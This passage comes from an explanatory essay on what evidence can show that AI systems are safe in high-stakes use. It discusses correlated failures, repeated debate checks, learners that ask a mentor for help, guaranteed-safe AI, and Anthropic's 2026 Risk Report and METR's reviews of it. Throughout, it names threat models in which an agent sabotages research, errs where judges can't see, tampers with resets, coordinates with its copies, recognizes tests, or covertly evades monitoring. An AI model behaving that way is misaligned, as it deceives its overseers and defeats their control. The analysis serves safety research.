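In a high-stakes setting, claims 3 and 4 both fail because the first serious error may come before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on the agent's candidate actions before it takes any of them. If the error rate among these candidates stays below ε, generating many candidates for each decision could reduce the regret further. They think this might repair claim 3, but only part of claim 4. They also suggest, though only as a guess, that human judges are less likely to miss severe errors, so the remaining errors would be harmless.

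### Failures that fall together

The figure of one in 10¹⁸ assumed that errors are independent. Without that assumption, we can only use Markov's inequality to bound the risk. If an agent averages ten bad actions per run, the chance of 50 or more in a run can be as high as 10/50, or 20%. An agent reaches this limit if it takes no bad actions in four runs out of five and exactly 50 in the fifth. At two runs a day, it would sabotage some research every two and a half days, even though its error rate is still 0.1%.

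Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as a competent adversary could make it, and that the agent may choose to err where the judges can't detect the error. Resetting the data center is meant to stop errors in different runs from adding up to one plan, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the others would do.

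Copies of a model can fail at the same time. If an assistant gives a million answers a day for 1,000 days, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean 1,000 failures every day, or a million failures on one day and none on the others. For refunds, the total cost is the same either way. But if the assistant tells a bank's customers to withdraw their savings, a thousand bad answers a day might do little damage, while a million in one day could bring down the bank. The formula for expected harm is still correct, but the average harm per failure now depends on how the failures are spread over time, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

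Failures can also fall on the decisions with the most at stake. If one decision in 1,000 has $1 million at stake and each of the others has $5, a system that fails at random on 0.1% of decisions costs about $1 per decision on average. A system that fails on exactly the million-dollar decisions has the same failure rate but costs an average of $1,000 per decision.

Both patterns can occur without a hostile model. A software update or a widely shared jailbreak affects every copy at once, and high-stakes decisions are often unusual ones, for which the model has had little training. A model that looked for opportunities to cause harm would make these patterns much more likely.

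### From average reliability to robustness

For some computations, there is a complete answer to the problem of badly timed failures. Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to make a program reliable on every input when it is only reliable on average. One of their examples is a function f with the property that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), in arithmetic where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Suppose a program computes f correctly on all but 0.1% of inputs, and the user needs f(x) for an input on which it may be wrong:

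1. The user picks a random number r.
2. The user runs the program on r and, separately, on x − r.
3. The user adds the two results, which gives f(x) if both are right.

Taken alone, each of the two inputs is completely random, so the program is wrong on each with probability 0.1%. By the union bound, the sum is wrong with probability at most 0.2%, whatever x is. Repeating this three times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority lowers this bound to about one in 83,000. The program can't fail selectively on important inputs because it is never given them. The guarantee does require that the program's answer to each input not depend on what else the user has asked.

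Nobody knows how to split a question about drug doses into random questions in this way, but developers can repeat a check. Buhl and colleagues propose having a separately trained checker debate the research agent's paper n times before anyone uses it, and accepting the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five with a probability of one in 100,000. But if one false paper in 100 had a flaw that the judges never recognize, about 1% of false papers would pass no matter how many debates there were. Repetition removes only random errors, and an agent would exploit the systematic ones that remain.

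### Learners that ask for help

Another reply is to build systems that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask someone what to do. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell analyzed such a learner in 2024. In their model, the learner can ask a mentor in any round. It tries to maximize its chance of getting through every round without catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. If the valve system had a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each decision, its chance of getting through a year's 3,650 decisions would be under 3%.

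Their first result is negative. In general, a learner must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The positive result needs two further assumptions:

- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a class simple enough that a standard algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless.
- **Similar situations.** If the learner copies what the mentor would do in a slightly different situation, the added risk is at most proportional to the difference between the situations.

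The learner chooses an action with a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help if the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero.

This guarantee is much better for high stakes than an average because it covers the whole sequence of decisions and doesn't require failures to be independent. The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied also asks for help, but it needs the true model of its demonstrator to be among the models it considers. Plaut's learner instead needs a measure of distance that tracks danger, and nobody has a reliable one for language. A jailbreak may differ from a refused request by a few words, and a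 prompt dated January 2, 2028 is very close to one dated December 31, 2027. The theorem also applies to an algorithm that asks for help whenever its rule requires it. A company that has trained an assistant by other means can't assume that the assistant will ask.

The mentor's own failures also remain. If the plant's best engineer has a 1% chance of causing an explosion over ten years, a perfect learner has about the same chance.

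### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers conclude that high-stakes systems need a different kind of evidence altogether. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers should produce quantitative guarantees with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
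- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

Such a proof could cover coordinated failures and inputs that no test has included. The system that fails only after 2027, for example, would not get a certificate if the world model covered 2028. Supporters point out that society already expects aircraft and nuclear plants to meet quantitative safety targets, and that passing tests is weak evidence about a system that might recognize when it is being tested.

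Critics accept that such proofs are possible but doubt that they would hold in the real world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof about physical harm is only as good as the model of the world it relies on, and that no one can model a human body, let alone a society, in enough detail. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on living people. AI systems that are good at mathematics make the verifier easier to build, but they don't supply the measurements needed for such predictions.

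Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be detailed if it is conservative. To prove that the valve stays shut above a certain pressure, an engineer needs to model the valve and its sensors, not the whole plant. This works for narrow systems with a clear specification, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant, where harm depends on what a reader does with an answer. Even for the valve, the formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applies, because the world model is part of the argument and may be flawed.

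People also disagree about whether it makes sense to demand numbers yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra worries that people are planning to verify and audit claims that companies don't yet make in a form anyone could check, and wants companies to publish the evidence first. A required number would be little use if each company could choose how to produce it.

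### What current safety claims rest on

The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from the AI company Anthropic contains one of the most detailed safety arguments so far. One part considers whether the company's models might autonomously undermine an organization, for example by altering the results of safety research. The argument has eight main claims, all stated in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely".

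The report reasons differently about reversible and irreversible threats. For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If monitoring catches one bad action in ten and sabotage takes 50 independent actions, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5%. For an irreversible act that takes a single action, the chance is 10%. If the model can tell where the monitoring is weak, all 50 actions may go unnoticed.

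The argument therefore depends heavily on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If the models had such capabilities, failing to observe misbehavior would be poor evidence that they behave well. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

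In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, published an outside assessment of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

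The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Low failure rates could support parts of Anthropic's case, such as claims about how often a known kind of misbehavior occurs or how much of it the monitors catch. They can't support the claim about covert capabilities, because a model with such capabilities could keep its measured failure rate low. Limited ability is better evidence for that claim, since a model that can't carry out a plan is safe whatever its goals. But that evidence stops applying as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capabilities as one reason for agreeing that the risk from Claude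 Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

Anthropic has since raised its own risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. The commentary also mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. A gap like that is a coordinated failure of a safeguard. Testing the classifier wouldn't reveal the gap if the problem was where the company applied it.

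In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the section on AI systems that speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
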